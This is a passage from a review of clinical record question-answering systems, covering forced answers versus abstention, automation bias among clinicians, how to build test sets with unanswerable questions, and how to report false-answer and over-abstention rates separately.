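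Lehman and colleagues applied their cut-off before the last search, so nothing could remove a poor sentence afterwards. Majeedi and colleagues apply theirs at the end, so it can remove such sentences. A developer who copied only the first prompt from Majeedi and colleagues would get the forced links without this protection.

The competition did not require a link for every sentence. The organizers of the previous edition, ArchEHR-QA (2025), stated that a sentence in an answer could have no support in the note. *QU-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (AL-Smadi, 2026) reproduces a case from the 2026 data in which a patient asks how a migraine could make her head spin. Two of the six sentences in the clinician's answer have no linked evidence because they draw on general medical knowledge. One explains that a migraine with aura can cause dizziness. Majeedi and colleagues' first prompt would require the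 model to attach a line from the patient's note to that statement.

AL-Smadi trained one part of his system on such cases, pairing each unsupported answer sentence with two random note sentences as examples of text that should not be linked. But the system can still be forced to choose a sentence, because this part divides every note sentence's score by the highest score in the note. The top sentence gets 1.0 however low its original score was, provided it was positive. The cut-off is 0.10, and this part's vote is just large enough to select a sentence on its own. At least one note sentence will therefore normally be selected for each answer, much as softmax can give a high probability to the best of several bad spans.

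In another of the competition's tasks, systems pick out the note sentences needed to answer a question. In *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score each sentence from 1 to 5 and kept those that scored at least 4. If no sentence scored that high, the system accepted those that scored 3, a level meant for background such as admission dates. They did this so that the next stage, which writes the answer, would not be left without evidence.

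They also added a fallback that used the first three sentences of the note as evidence if the model's provider blocked the request or the reply came back in the wrong format. In a case that AL-Smadi reproduces, the question is why a patient needed a cardiac catheterization. The first three sentences of that note are a section heading, an account of what caused the patient's symptoms, and a normal check of an implanted defibrillator. The competition's annotators marked nine sentences in the note as relevant to the question, but none of these three.

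## How an unsupported answer can mislead a clinician

An obviously irrelevant sentence wastes a few seconds of a clinician's time, but an unsupported sentence that looks like an answer is more dangerous because she may act on it.

### Five routes to a wrong conclusion

Suppose the man in the invented record has several more notes, and a clinician asks the five questions below. His notes answer none of them, but the system cannot decline.

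| Question | Text the system returns | Where the text comes from | What she may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What dose of cefazolin is he on? | "1.25 g every 12 hours" | A progress note about vancomycin, his previous antibiotic | This is the cefazolin dose |
| What dose of warfarin does he take? | "warfarin 5 mg daily" | The 2021 summary; another clinic has since halved the dose | He still takes 5 mg |
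| Has he had a stroke? | "stroke at 60" | The family history, under "Father" | He had a stroke |
| Is he allergic to penicillin? | "No rash" | The skin examination on admission | He has no allergy |
| Has the infection cleared? | "Discharged to rehabilitation on cefazolin for six weeks" | The March summary | The infection is under control |

**A clinician can mistake a near miss for the answer.** The vancomycin line names the drug, so a clinician who saw the whole line would probably notice the error, but the span contains only the dose. A near miss can be hard to spot even in full. Sinha and McDonald showed their models an example in which the question is about gallbladder stones, while the report describes a stone in the bile duct of a patient who no longer has a gallbladder. A hurried reader could easily accept that as a yes.

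**A clinician may take an old fact as current.** Notes often mix past and present in one line. Mahbub and colleagues quote "denies recent use, hx ivdu, claims last use years ago", where "hx ivdu" means a history of intravenous drug use. If a system copied only "hx ivdu", the reader would have to guess whether the patient still injects drugs. Scout, a language-model tool used at Duke University's hospitals, has made similar mistakes. It answers questions about a patient's record and links its claims to their sources. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues checked 187 of its claims about five patients by hand. They found no invented content, but some claims relied on an old note that a newer one contradicted.

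**A system may mistake a relative's illness for the patient's.** A family history lists diseases that the patient may not have, and the word "father" can be some distance from the illness. Language models also mix up who did what. Shah and colleagues found that this was a common error in summaries from the ChatEHR pilot, along with mixing up the order of events and confusing numbers. After the launch, they used an automated method to estimate that each summary had an average of 2.33 unsupported claims. That estimate may be too high, because when Gao and colleagues used a similar method on Scout, 11 of the 17 claims it flagged had support in the chart.

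**A clinician can mistake a missing record for a negative finding.** "No rash" accurately describes the man's skin on one day, but no note mentions allergies, so the record doesn't show whether he is allergic to penicillin. A clinician could wrongly take either that answer or an empty result as evidence that he isn't. Tests can easily miss this problem. Mahbub and colleagues discarded every note that contained none of their keywords for injection drug use, so their results don't show what the system would return from a note that doesn't mention the subject.

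**A quotation can be true without answering the question.** The line about cefazolin is accurate, recent and about the right infection, but it describes the treatment plan. A reader may infer that the treatment is working, which only something like a repeat blood culture or scan would show. This is probably the hardest of the five errors to catch, because a reader who checks the source will find that the quotation is correct.

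### When a missing finding counts as normal

Vera Zúñiga measured how clinical risk scores change when missing findings are treated as normal. On HEART, the chest-pain score, a total of 0 to 3 means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. Suppose a note documents findings worth 2 points but omits troponin, a blood marker of heart damage that can add up to 2 more. The true total could be 2 to 4, but treating the missing troponin as normal gives 2, which is low risk. A safer program calculates the possible range and requests the troponin result when that range covers two risk categories, as it does here.

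The experiment used six such calculators and 1,200 simulated emergency patients at each level of missing information. The conditions were close to ideal, because each program started with every documented fact, without reading errors, and a simulated clinician answered its questions truthfully. However, troponin results were sometimes not yet available.

| Chance that any given finding was missing | Patients whose risk category the note left open | Correct category if missing means normal | Correct category if the program asks |
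|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 61% | 89.9% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 82% | 82.4% | 99.4% |

In the last row, the note was enough to determine the category for fewer than one patient in five, but treating missing findings as normal still gave the right category for more than four in five, probably because most of those findings were normal. The guess fails for patients whose missing finding was abnormal, and these are the patients a risk score is meant to find.

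In the main version of the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 read notes about the simulated patients. Treating gaps as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category, compared with 0.1% for the program that asked. Vera Zúñiga then made the simulated clinician less reliable, so that it sometimes gave a wrong answer or none. The two approaches now had nearly the same accuracy, 88% and 87%, because an abstention counted as an error. But treating gaps as normal still put 8.4% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.3% for the program that asked.

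The gap may be a different size in real hospitals. The simulation removed normal and abnormal findings equally often, but doctors probably record abnormal findings more reliably, which would make "normal" a safer guess when a finding is missing. Real clinicians also can't always supply a missing fact. Still, a clinician who uses a question-answering system to fill in a score could make the same mistake one finding at a time.

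### Why a quotation can look more trustworthy than it is

An extractive system cannot invent a drug or a dose, but it can quote text that doesn't answer the question. A reader can't detect that mistake by confirming that the words are in the chart. The quotation also carries a colleague's authority. The doctor who wrote "No rash" did examine the patient, but was not answering a question about allergies.

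*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a dermatology experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system built on a language model, with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

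CORA helped overall, raising the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the physicians were much worse at resisting its errors when a passage seemed to support them:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

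Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question, and that the physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing. A passage in a patient's notes can likewise be on topic without answering the question.

The second row of the table rests on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not control which passages seemed supportive. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its passages more favorably, in which case the answer itself changed her mind. No group saw CORA's answers without passages, so the study cannot separate the effect of the passages from that of the answers.

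The physicians' judgments were still useful on average. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage, and on 66% of the others.

### Why a quotation is also quicker to check

A clinician can check a quotation in one place in one note, but a paragraph of free prose may combine facts from several notes, and without links she has to trace each one. This difficulty could affect her judgment as well as take up her time, because people tend to defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

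Copying text word for word from the record also prevents some errors. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task in Scout found that it sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. In response, Duke's developers made Scout copy medication information verbatim and barred it from calculating doses (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*).

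Gao and colleagues ran a randomized trial of Scout with 20 participants from seven specialties. Each completed a realistic task for ten patients, five with Scout and five with the record alone. The average time was 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it, even though the researchers had asked participants to verify their work. Senior physicians, who did not know which method had produced each result, rated the Scout results about as accurate as the others and somewhat more complete. But the researchers did not plant any errors, so the trial does not show whether participants would have caught a claim that its source did not support.

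A tighter link to the source may speed up checking further. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a design in which clicking a sentence in a summary opens the original note at the matching sentence. The 46 clinicians who tried it on invented charts rated it highly and said it made checking easier. The study did not measure how long they took or whether they found errors, and a company, Abstractive Health, took part in it.

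The design also forces a choice, because the software links each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the note, however weak the match. If the similarity is at least 0.70, the software classes the summary sentence as "verified". But a sentence in the note can be similar to the summary sentence without supporting it. For example, "He had a stroke" and "His father had a stroke" could easily score as similar.

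None of this helps if clinicians don't open the sources, and there is little evidence on how often they do. Yeh and colleagues analyzed 80,465 Scout tasks by 2,635 users, who could open the source of any claim with a click. The main text of their paper does not report how often users opened sources, and neither does the main text of the earlier trial.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Two recent randomized trials tested it by planting errors in a language model's advice.

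The first study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in mid-2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to use advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

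Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). These scores cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with planted errors was probably larger. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

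*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial with 72 physicians and advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In that trial, accuracy warnings raised scores by 7.6 points, with a wide confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

Experience seems to reduce the problem but not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. The researchers had made up the suggestions and kept the first ten correct to build trust, so the figures may overstate how much a real product would mislead readers.

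Other results look much milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Much of the contrast comes from what each study counts. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right. Counted the same way, only about 2% of decisions by Chanda and colleagues' physicians involved giving up a right answer when CORA was wrong. Among just the cases where the physicians were initially right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer 35% of the time. This second kind of rate is more relevant to forced answers, because a system that answers an unanswerable question is always giving unsupported advice.

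The randomized trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides some evidence against a large effect in practice. It compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the comparison would probably not detect an occasional wrong fact that a doctor had accepted.

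### What the evidence leaves out

All these experiments with wrong advice concern diagnosis, image reading or general medical questions. None tested whether clinicians notice when a line from a patient's record doesn't answer their question.

Clinicians might do worse at catching wrong answers in record searches. Chanda and colleagues' physicians had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, so they could compare the two. A clinician who asks what dose of warfarin a new patient takes usually has no answer of her own. But the answer to a question about a record has a definite source, and opening the 2021 summary would show her the date. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger without a trial that plants wrong lines in record searches.

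No study appears to have measured harm to patients from forced answers. Yeh and colleagues say they did not establish Scout's effects on safety and lacked a complete series of incidents. In the earlier Scout trial, an automated check flagged errors and rated none of them likely to cause even moderate harm, but this was a prediction from the text. Sinha and McDonald say their false-answer and over-abstention rates do not measure clinical harm. The concern therefore rests on two separate findings, that systems often give false answers and that, in other settings, clinicians often accept wrong advice.

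### The opposite harm

A system that declines too often also causes harm. The simplest harm is lost time, because the clinician has to search the chart herself. In the Scout trial, working without the tool added nearly four minutes per patient. Those tasks were larger than a single question, but an emergency physician has only a few minutes for each chart.

The more serious risk is that the clinician never finds the fact. One ChatEHR pilot user described a lymph node biopsy that pathologists could not classify after almost 70 special stains. ChatEHR found that another hospital had diagnosed a type of skin cancer, which led the team to consult skin pathologists and reach a definite diagnosis. If the system had declined, the team might not have known to look for an earlier diagnosis. This case is a single anecdote from a paper by the tool's developers.

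*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found that missing information was the main problem in AI summaries of notes, and argues that omissions are harder to detect than invented content. A reader can check a false statement, but nothing in the summary shows that something was left out. An abstention should be safer than an omission in a summary, because the clinician can see that the system gave no answer.

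That advantage disappears if she reads the abstention as a negative finding. Suppose a 2019 radiology note records that the man reacted badly to contrast dye, but the system declines to answer when she asks about such reactions. If she concludes that he has had none, she may order a scan with the same dye. A false answer such as "No rash" could lead her to the same decision, so a hospital choosing a confidence threshold has to weigh both errors.

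## Building a test set that contains questions without answers

A hospital can weigh false answers against over-abstentions only if it knows how often its system makes each mistake. To measure both, it needs some test questions that can be answered from the notes and some that can't. The unanswerable ones are harder to collect because nobody marks where a fact is missing from a note, and how testers obtain them heavily affects a system's score.

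### Four sources of unanswerable questions

The table applies four common methods to the March discharge summary from the invented record.

| Method | Example | What the test can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Pair a question with an unrelated note | Ask "Why does he take warfarin?" about a stranger's note on a broken wrist | Whether the system resists text that resembles an answer |
| Remove the evidence | Delete the line about his discharge on cefazolin, then ask which antibiotic he went home on | That the answer may survive elsewhere: the summary still mentions the change to cefazolin |
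| Write a near miss on purpose | Ask "When did he restart cefazolin?", because the summary gives a restart date for warfarin | How the system handles the questions clinicians really ask |
| Write the question before reading the note | A rehabilitation doctor who knows only the diagnosis asks "Can he walk unaided?" | Rare but dangerous near misses, unless the test is large |

### Notes that never mention the subject

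Pairing questions with unrelated notes is the easiest method, since a program can do it thousands of times. But if a question about warfarin is paired with a note that never mentions it, a system can decline correctly just by noticing that the word is missing. Pairing can also produce wrong labels, because the unrelated note sometimes contains an answer that is worded differently.

In *Adapting and evaluating a deep learning language model for clinical why-question answering*, Wen, Elwazir and colleagues (2019) trained BERT models on questions such as why a patient's stress test was rescheduled. They used a program to create unanswerable questions, for which neither the question's key concept nor the answer appeared in the note. The final model declined 99.9% of these, or one false answer in 1,169 questions. On the answerable questions, it returned exactly the right words only 67.9% of the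 time.

The artificial unanswerable questions were too easy to distinguish better models from worse ones. When Wen and colleagues compared five ways of training the model, exact-match accuracy ranged from 59.9% to 67.2% on the answerable questions, but only from 99.4% to 99.7% on the unanswerable ones.

The final model also declined too often. A cardiologist reviewed 100 answerable questions for which its output shared no words with the reference answer. The model had declined 43 of them, and in 19 of those it had ranked the right answer second, behind declining. Wen and colleagues took this as a sign that their artificial questions were noisy. Another possible cause is that the model read at most 128 tokens at a time, so most of the passages it read would have lacked the answer even when the full note contained it.

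Mahbub and colleagues separately tested the model on 443 notes that contained none of their drug-use keywords. They asked whether each patient had ever injected drugs, and the model correctly returned an empty answer for about 88% of the notes. In a tenth of the errors, it returned the word "empty", which is unlikely to mislead anyone.

The labels in this check depend on the keyword list, which did not include fentanyl, so a note that said only "injects fentanyl" could have counted as having no answer. The check also left out a harder case, in which a note records that a patient has injected drugs but not when he last did so. A clinician who asks about his last use could get a line about his drug history with no date.

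### When most of the test has no answer

*Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* (Lanz, Datseris and colleagues, 2026) shows how a large number of easy items can raise an average. Its system fills in a registry form from a patient's discharge summary, using one model to find the supporting text and another to turn that text into an answer. Clinicians had marked any supporting text for 181,204 form items, and 115,203 (64%) had none.

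Across five languages, the system correctly filled in 95% of the items that had no supporting text and 77% of the items that had some. The form still requires an entry for items without supporting text, often a default value, so they are not quite unanswerable questions. A system that has learned the usual default gets credit for entering it.

The first model was nearly perfect at recognizing summaries that held no evidence. Its F1 score averaged 85% over all items but only 62% when there was evidence, and in those cases it found exactly the right text 45% of the time.

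Lanz and colleagues also trained evidence-finding models on summaries in some languages and tested them on a language left out of training. These models averaged 62% to 63%. A program that always reported "no evidence" would score about the same, because about 63% of the items in the five languages have no supporting text.

Part of the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions is unavoidable, because a system only has to decline an unanswerable question but must find the right words to answer an answerable one. Comparing different kinds of unanswerable questions gives stronger evidence that some are too easy. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the best overall score was 67.6% when people wrote questions that only seemed answerable, compared with 83.0% when the questions came from other paragraphs and 89.6% when a program made them by swapping words.

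### Clues in the question itself

A model can sometimes guess, without reading the note, that a question is unanswerable. The model Moon and colleagues trained scored 0.93 on questions about drugs with no documented reason and 0.54 on questions with a single answer.

The five most common drugs in the answerable questions included warfarin (as Coumadin) and vancomycin. None of them was among the top five in the unanswerable questions, which included docusate (a stool softener) and aspirin. Moon and colleagues suggest that the reason for some drugs may go undocumented because it is self-evident. That would make the missing reasons realistic, but a model could still learn to decline questions about docusate regardless of what the note says, a possibility they did not test.

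Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained a model to predict from the question alone whether the accompanying Wikipedia article answered it. For Google queries, the model was right 73% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. A hospital can run the same check on its own questions. If a model that never sees the notes does well, the test is partly measuring how the questions are worded.

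### Removing the evidence

Another method is to start with an answerable question and delete the passage that answers it. The rest of the note still discusses the subject, so a system should need more than a search for a drug's name to recognize that the question has no answer. Outside medicine, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses a set of unsolvable mathematics problems, some made by deleting key information.

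Deletion is riskier in medical records because they contain duplicate information. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) points out that the same fact can appear in a progress note, a discharge summary and a nursing flowsheet, under different labels. If a tester deletes only one copy, the question can still be answered from another, and a system that does so would lose marks for a correct answer.

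*EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about discharge summaries, counts a source as necessary only if removing it would leave part of the answer unsupported, a rule it uses to choose which sources to cite. If two notes each contain the full answer, neither is necessary, so the tester has to delete the passage from both to make the question unanswerable. Cahoon and colleagues' question generator links each supporting fact to the places where it occurs in the record, which would provide a first list of passages to delete. A person should still read what remains, because a program could miss a paraphrase.

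Deletion can also leave traces, such as a "Discharge medications" heading with nothing under it. A system that learns to decline when a heading is empty may still answer from an ordinary note whose author never recorded the fact.

### Near misses written on purpose

A tester can write near misses that test for mistakes that would be dangerous in practice. For example, if the family history mentions a father's stroke, she can ask when the patient had his stroke. But people who write questions with the text in front of them tend to produce neat contradictions, which models can learn to spot.

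Asai and Choi compared how well strong models predicted whether a text contained an answer. On SQuAD 2.0, where crowdworkers had written near misses, the model was right 94.1% of the time. On two datasets whose questions came from people who had not seen the text, the models were right 82.5% and 79.4% of the time. The comparison is inexact because each dataset had its own model and the texts in the other two were much longer. Still, Asai and Choi argue that real questions are harder partly because a text can answer them incompletely, while SQuAD 2.0's near misses are clearly unanswerable by design.

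Software can help produce difficult examples. *AGent* (2023) describes a pipeline that generates candidate unanswerable questions and trains six models to identify the challenging ones. In a manual check of 100 candidates from each of two datasets, one from the first and two from the second were answerable. That error rate is low, but the datasets were general, and someone with clinical knowledge would need to check questions about a patient's record.

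### Questions written before anyone reads the report

A question is most realistic when its writer doesn't know whether the text contains the answer. *RadQA* (Soni, Gudala and colleagues, 2022) contains such questions for 1,009 radiology reports from 100 intensive-care patients. Physicians wrote the questions after seeing only the referral, in which a doctor requests a scan and gives the reason for it. In one referral, a doctor asked radiology to look for heart failure and fluid around the lungs in a 64-year-old man. Questions based on it included "Is there any sign of pleural effusion?" and "Did the cardiac silhouette enlarge?"

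The physicians then read the full reports and marked the shortest span that answered each question, or marked the question unanswerable. They could mark one span in the Findings section, which describes the images, and another in the Impression, which summarizes them. Each of the 3,074 questions therefore appears twice in the dataset, once for each section, giving 6,148 entries, of which 1,754 (29%) are unanswerable.

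The share of unanswerable questions depends on what the question writers already know, so a hospital should not assume that its own share will be 29%. In an earlier news dataset that Rajpurkar and colleagues mention, the writers had seen a summary of each article, and only 9.5% of their questions were unanswerable. About half of the Google queries that Asai and Choi used were unanswerable. RadQA's writers knew why the doctor had ordered the scan, and radiologists write their reports with that reason in mind. RadQA therefore probably has fewer unanswerable questions than a clinician would ask while reading an unfamiliar chart.

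Writing questions first does not guarantee they are difficult, either. Asai and Choi examined 50 queries that both their question-only model and a full reading model had classified correctly. About a third were too vague or not valid questions. A test with many such questions would mostly measure whether the system can recognize a bad question.

### emrQA and its limits

emrQA is much larger than RadQA, but without unanswerable questions it cannot produce a false-answer rate by itself. Its templates also make it repetitive. The version that Soni and colleagues describe has an average of 241 questions per note, compared with about 6 per report in RadQA.

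In *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020) had experts answer 50 questions from each of emrQA's two largest parts, one on medications and one on relations, such as which treatment a patient received for a problem. emrQA's answer matched the expert's exactly for 92% of the relation questions but only 26% of the medication questions. Many source notes split sentences across lines, and emrQA often used a whole line as the answer. For one question about the dose of hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, emrQA's answer includes the dose of a second drug and then stops mid-sentence.

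The questions were also easy to match to their answers. In the same samples, 96% of the medication answers and all the relation answers contained the key phrase from the question. A model trained on 20% of the medication questions, or 5% of the relation questions, did about as well as one trained on all of them.

ClinicalBERT's F1 score fell sharply, from 93% on emrQA to 60% on 50 new questions that medical experts wrote about notes from a different source. It was 49% on the 17 new questions that did not resemble any emrQA template, though both sets of questions are small.

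emrQA's labels are also a poor guide to what a note lacks. Yue and colleagues reviewed 50 of a model's apparent errors on the relation questions, and in 18% of them the model had found a correct answer that emrQA did not list. A tester who assumed that a note without a marked answer had none would label some answerable questions as unanswerable.

### A model that declined everything

Soni and colleagues trained a BERT model on emrQA alone and tested it on RadQA. The model marked essentially every RadQA question unanswerable. Its exact-match and F1 scores were identical, at 25.08% on one set of test questions and 35.21% on another. Partly correct spans would have made F1 higher than exact match, so the model's scores must have come from declining to answer. A system that always declined would also score 25.08% on the RadQA test set that Sinha and McDonald used, where 154 of the 614 questions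 are unanswerable.

Every question in emrQA has an answer, but the model probably learned to decline because of how the notes were split during training. The notes average about 1,400 tokens, and the model read at most 384 at a time, so most windows of a note lacked the answer. Standard BERT training treats each of those windows as an example of "no answer". On radiology reports, where the questions and wording were unfamiliar, no span scored high enough to beat the no-answer option.

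This model had a false-answer rate of about zero but an over-abstention rate of about 100%. It declined nearly every question, so its low false-answer rate was not evidence that it read the reports well. When Soni and colleagues removed the option to decline, its overall score fell further, so the spans it would have returned were mostly poor. A test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked this useless model first.

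Training on RadQA itself worked much better, with or without training on another dataset first. The best 2022 model was trained on SQuAD 2.0 and then on RadQA, and it reached an F1 score of 63.55%. Starting with emrQA instead gave 61.60%. The two human annotators averaged 84.52%. Language models had narrowed the gap by 2026, but none that Sinha and McDonald tested reached the human average.

### Why each label needs two readers

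Even physicians often disagree about whether a report answers a question. In RadQA, two annotators marked each answer independently and then reconciled their differences. Soni and colleagues examined 100 questions on which the annotators had disagreed in any way. In 27% of these, one annotator marked a span and the other marked the question unanswerable. The annotators' spans matched exactly for only about half of all entries, so if the sample is typical, they disagreed about whether the report contained an answer for roughly 13% of all entries.

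One disputed question asked about fluid in the pulmonary interstitial spaces, which are inside the lung tissue. One annotator chose "pleural fluid layering on the right", a near miss because it describes fluid outside the lung. The final label was unanswerable. Another question asked whether an X-ray showed consolidated lungs. One annotator found no answer, but the two eventually agreed that "patchy opacities at both lung bases" answered it. With only one annotator, either question could have entered the test set with the wrong label.

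The stroke study had a similar problem. Two clinicians independently completed forms for 10 summaries. Of the questions that either of them answered, 24% were answered by only one because the other had left them out as irrelevant. Only one clinician annotated each of the remaining summaries. One person also reviewed all of Mahbub and colleagues' data, which they list as a limitation.

Wrong labels matter most when a system is good. About 7% of the questions labeled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 do have answers, so a perfect system would appear to have a false-answer rate of about 7%. Questions can also be wrongly labeled answerable. The cardiologist who reviewed Wen and colleagues' 100 misses judged that 14 of the supposedly answerable questions made no sense or had no answer in the text.

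### A procedure for a hospital

A hospital could build its own test set as follows:

1. **Define the searched text.** Write down whether the system searches one note or the whole record, and which note types and dates that includes. Label every question against exactly that text.
2. **Collect the questions first.** Choose patients at random from the service that will use the system. Show clinicians only what they would know before opening the chart, such as a referral or the reason for admission, and ask for one or two questions per patient.
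3. **Use two readers.** Have two clinicians independently mark every span that answers each question, or mark it unanswerable. They should count a recorded negative as an answer and put vague questions in a separate group. If the fact is elsewhere in the record, they should note where.
4. **Settle the disagreements.** Have the readers discuss each one, and bring in a third clinician if they can't agree. Do this in small batches at first, as Soni and colleagues did, so that the readers can correct a misunderstanding early.
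5. **Add near misses.** Take some of the answerable questions and change the drug, date, body part or person. Have the two readers check the results. Report these questions separately, because the tester decides how many there are.
6. **Check for shortcuts.** Score a program that always declines and a model that sees only the questions. The real system should clearly beat both.
7. **Separate the patients.** Use some patients to adjust the system and keep the others for the final test, so that no patient is in both groups.

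The precision of the false-answer rate depends on the number of unanswerable questions, however many answerable ones the test contains. This table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions:

| Unanswerable questions tested | If the system answers 10% of them | If it answers 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% to 21% | 19% to 44% |
| 100 | 6% to 17% | 22% to 40% |
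| 200 | 7% to 15% | 24% to 37% |
| 400 | 7% to 13% | 26% to 35% |

A test with 100 unanswerable questions can expose a serious problem but gives only a rough estimate of its size. In *M3* (2025), which describes a tool for querying a hospital database through a language model, the model correctly declined 69 of 100 such questions (confidence interval 59% to 77%). Even a system that gave no false answers in a test of this size could, in the long run, give them to almost 4% of unanswerable questions.

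Two hundred unanswerable questions are a reasonable target for a first test. If the share of questions that are unanswerable is close to RadQA's 29%, clinicians would need to write about 700 questions, which would also provide about 500 answerable ones. If the system declined 10% of the answerable questions, the interval for the over-abstention rate would be about 8% to 13%. A hospital could label 100 questions first to estimate its own share of unanswerable questions, then decide how many more to collect.

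These intervals assume that the questions are independent, but a model tends to perform similarly on questions about the same report. Sinha and McDonald's 154 unanswerable questions came from only 57 reports. For a model that answered 26% of them, the simple formula gives an interval of 20% to 33%, while their method, which accounts for the grouping, gave 18% to 35%. A test set with one or two questions about each of many patients will therefore usually give a more precise result than one with the same total number of questions about a few patients.

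## Measuring false answers and withheld answers separately

Most published tests of extractive systems summarize performance with one number, the F1 score. It depends on whether a system answers when it should and how well it chooses the words, so two systems with nearly the same score can differ twofold in how often they give false answers. A hospital also needs the false-answer rate and the over-abstention rate, which is how often a system declines to answer when the record contains the answer.

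### How token F1 works

Token F1 measures how far the system's words overlap with those of the reference answer. *SQuAD* (2016), the paper behind the original reading benchmark, set out the method. It ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and treats each answer as an unordered collection of words. Precision is the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the system returned. Then

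F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The overall score is the average over all questions.

Suppose a clinician asks which antibiotic the man in the invented record was discharged on. The reference answer is "cefazolin", and the system returns "cefazolin for six weeks". Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.40. She then asks whether he has injected drugs. The reference answer is "No history of injection drug use", and the system returns "injection drug use". Precision is 1 and recall is 3/6, so F1 is 0.67.

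The drug-use answer reverses what the doctor wrote, yet it scores higher than the antibiotic answer, which is merely wordy. This could happen often, because Soni and colleagues found that 23 of 100 answerable RadQA questions they sampled had a negated answer, such as "No pneumothorax". Exact match, a stricter measure, gives credit only for identical wording, so both answers would score zero.

### Two decisions in one score

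RadQA uses SQuAD 2.0's scoring rule, which gives 1 for a correct abstention and 0 for a false answer or an over-abstention. If *u* is the share of test questions that are unanswerable, the overall score is

F1 = *u* × (1 − false-answer rate) + (1 − *u*) × (1 − over-abstention rate) × extraction F1

Extraction F1 is the average F1 of the answers that the system gives to answerable questions.

A system can score well under this formula without ever declining to answer. RadQA's test set has 614 questions, of which 460 are answerable. A system that found the perfect span for all 460 but never declined would score 460/614, or 0.749. That is slightly better than the best of the 13 language models that Sinha and McDonald tested, even though the system would give false answers to all 154 unanswerable questions.

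The information needed to separate the errors is usually available. The official SQuAD 2.0 scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, also prints separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. The score on unanswerable questions is 1 minus the false-answer rate. The score on answerable questions falls both when a system declines too often and when it picks poor spans, so it doesn't measure withheld answers alone.

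Researchers often don't report separate rates for false and withheld answers. Sinha and McDonald point out that earlier RadQA papers gave only overall F1 and exact match. One of those papers describes RadQA-DPO, a model trained specifically for the task, which has a higher F1 (0.775) than any of the 13 language models. A hospital could not tell from those results how often the model gives false answers.

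It also helps to check how a paper defines its terms. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, compute "F1" from counts of right and wrong answers, with no credit for partial overlap. Their "false negative rate" combines declined questions with answers whose wording did not match, so it is not an over-abstention rate.

### Thirteen models on the same questions

Of Sinha and McDonald's 614 questions about 104 radiology reports, 154 are unanswerable. If a call to a model still failed after three attempts, the researchers counted it as an abstention, so technical failures could not inflate the false-answer rate. Only 3 of 31,928 predictions failed this way.

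The table shows eight of the models, tested without any worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | F1 | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.748 | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.738 | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.717 | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.714 | 16.2% | 5.7% |
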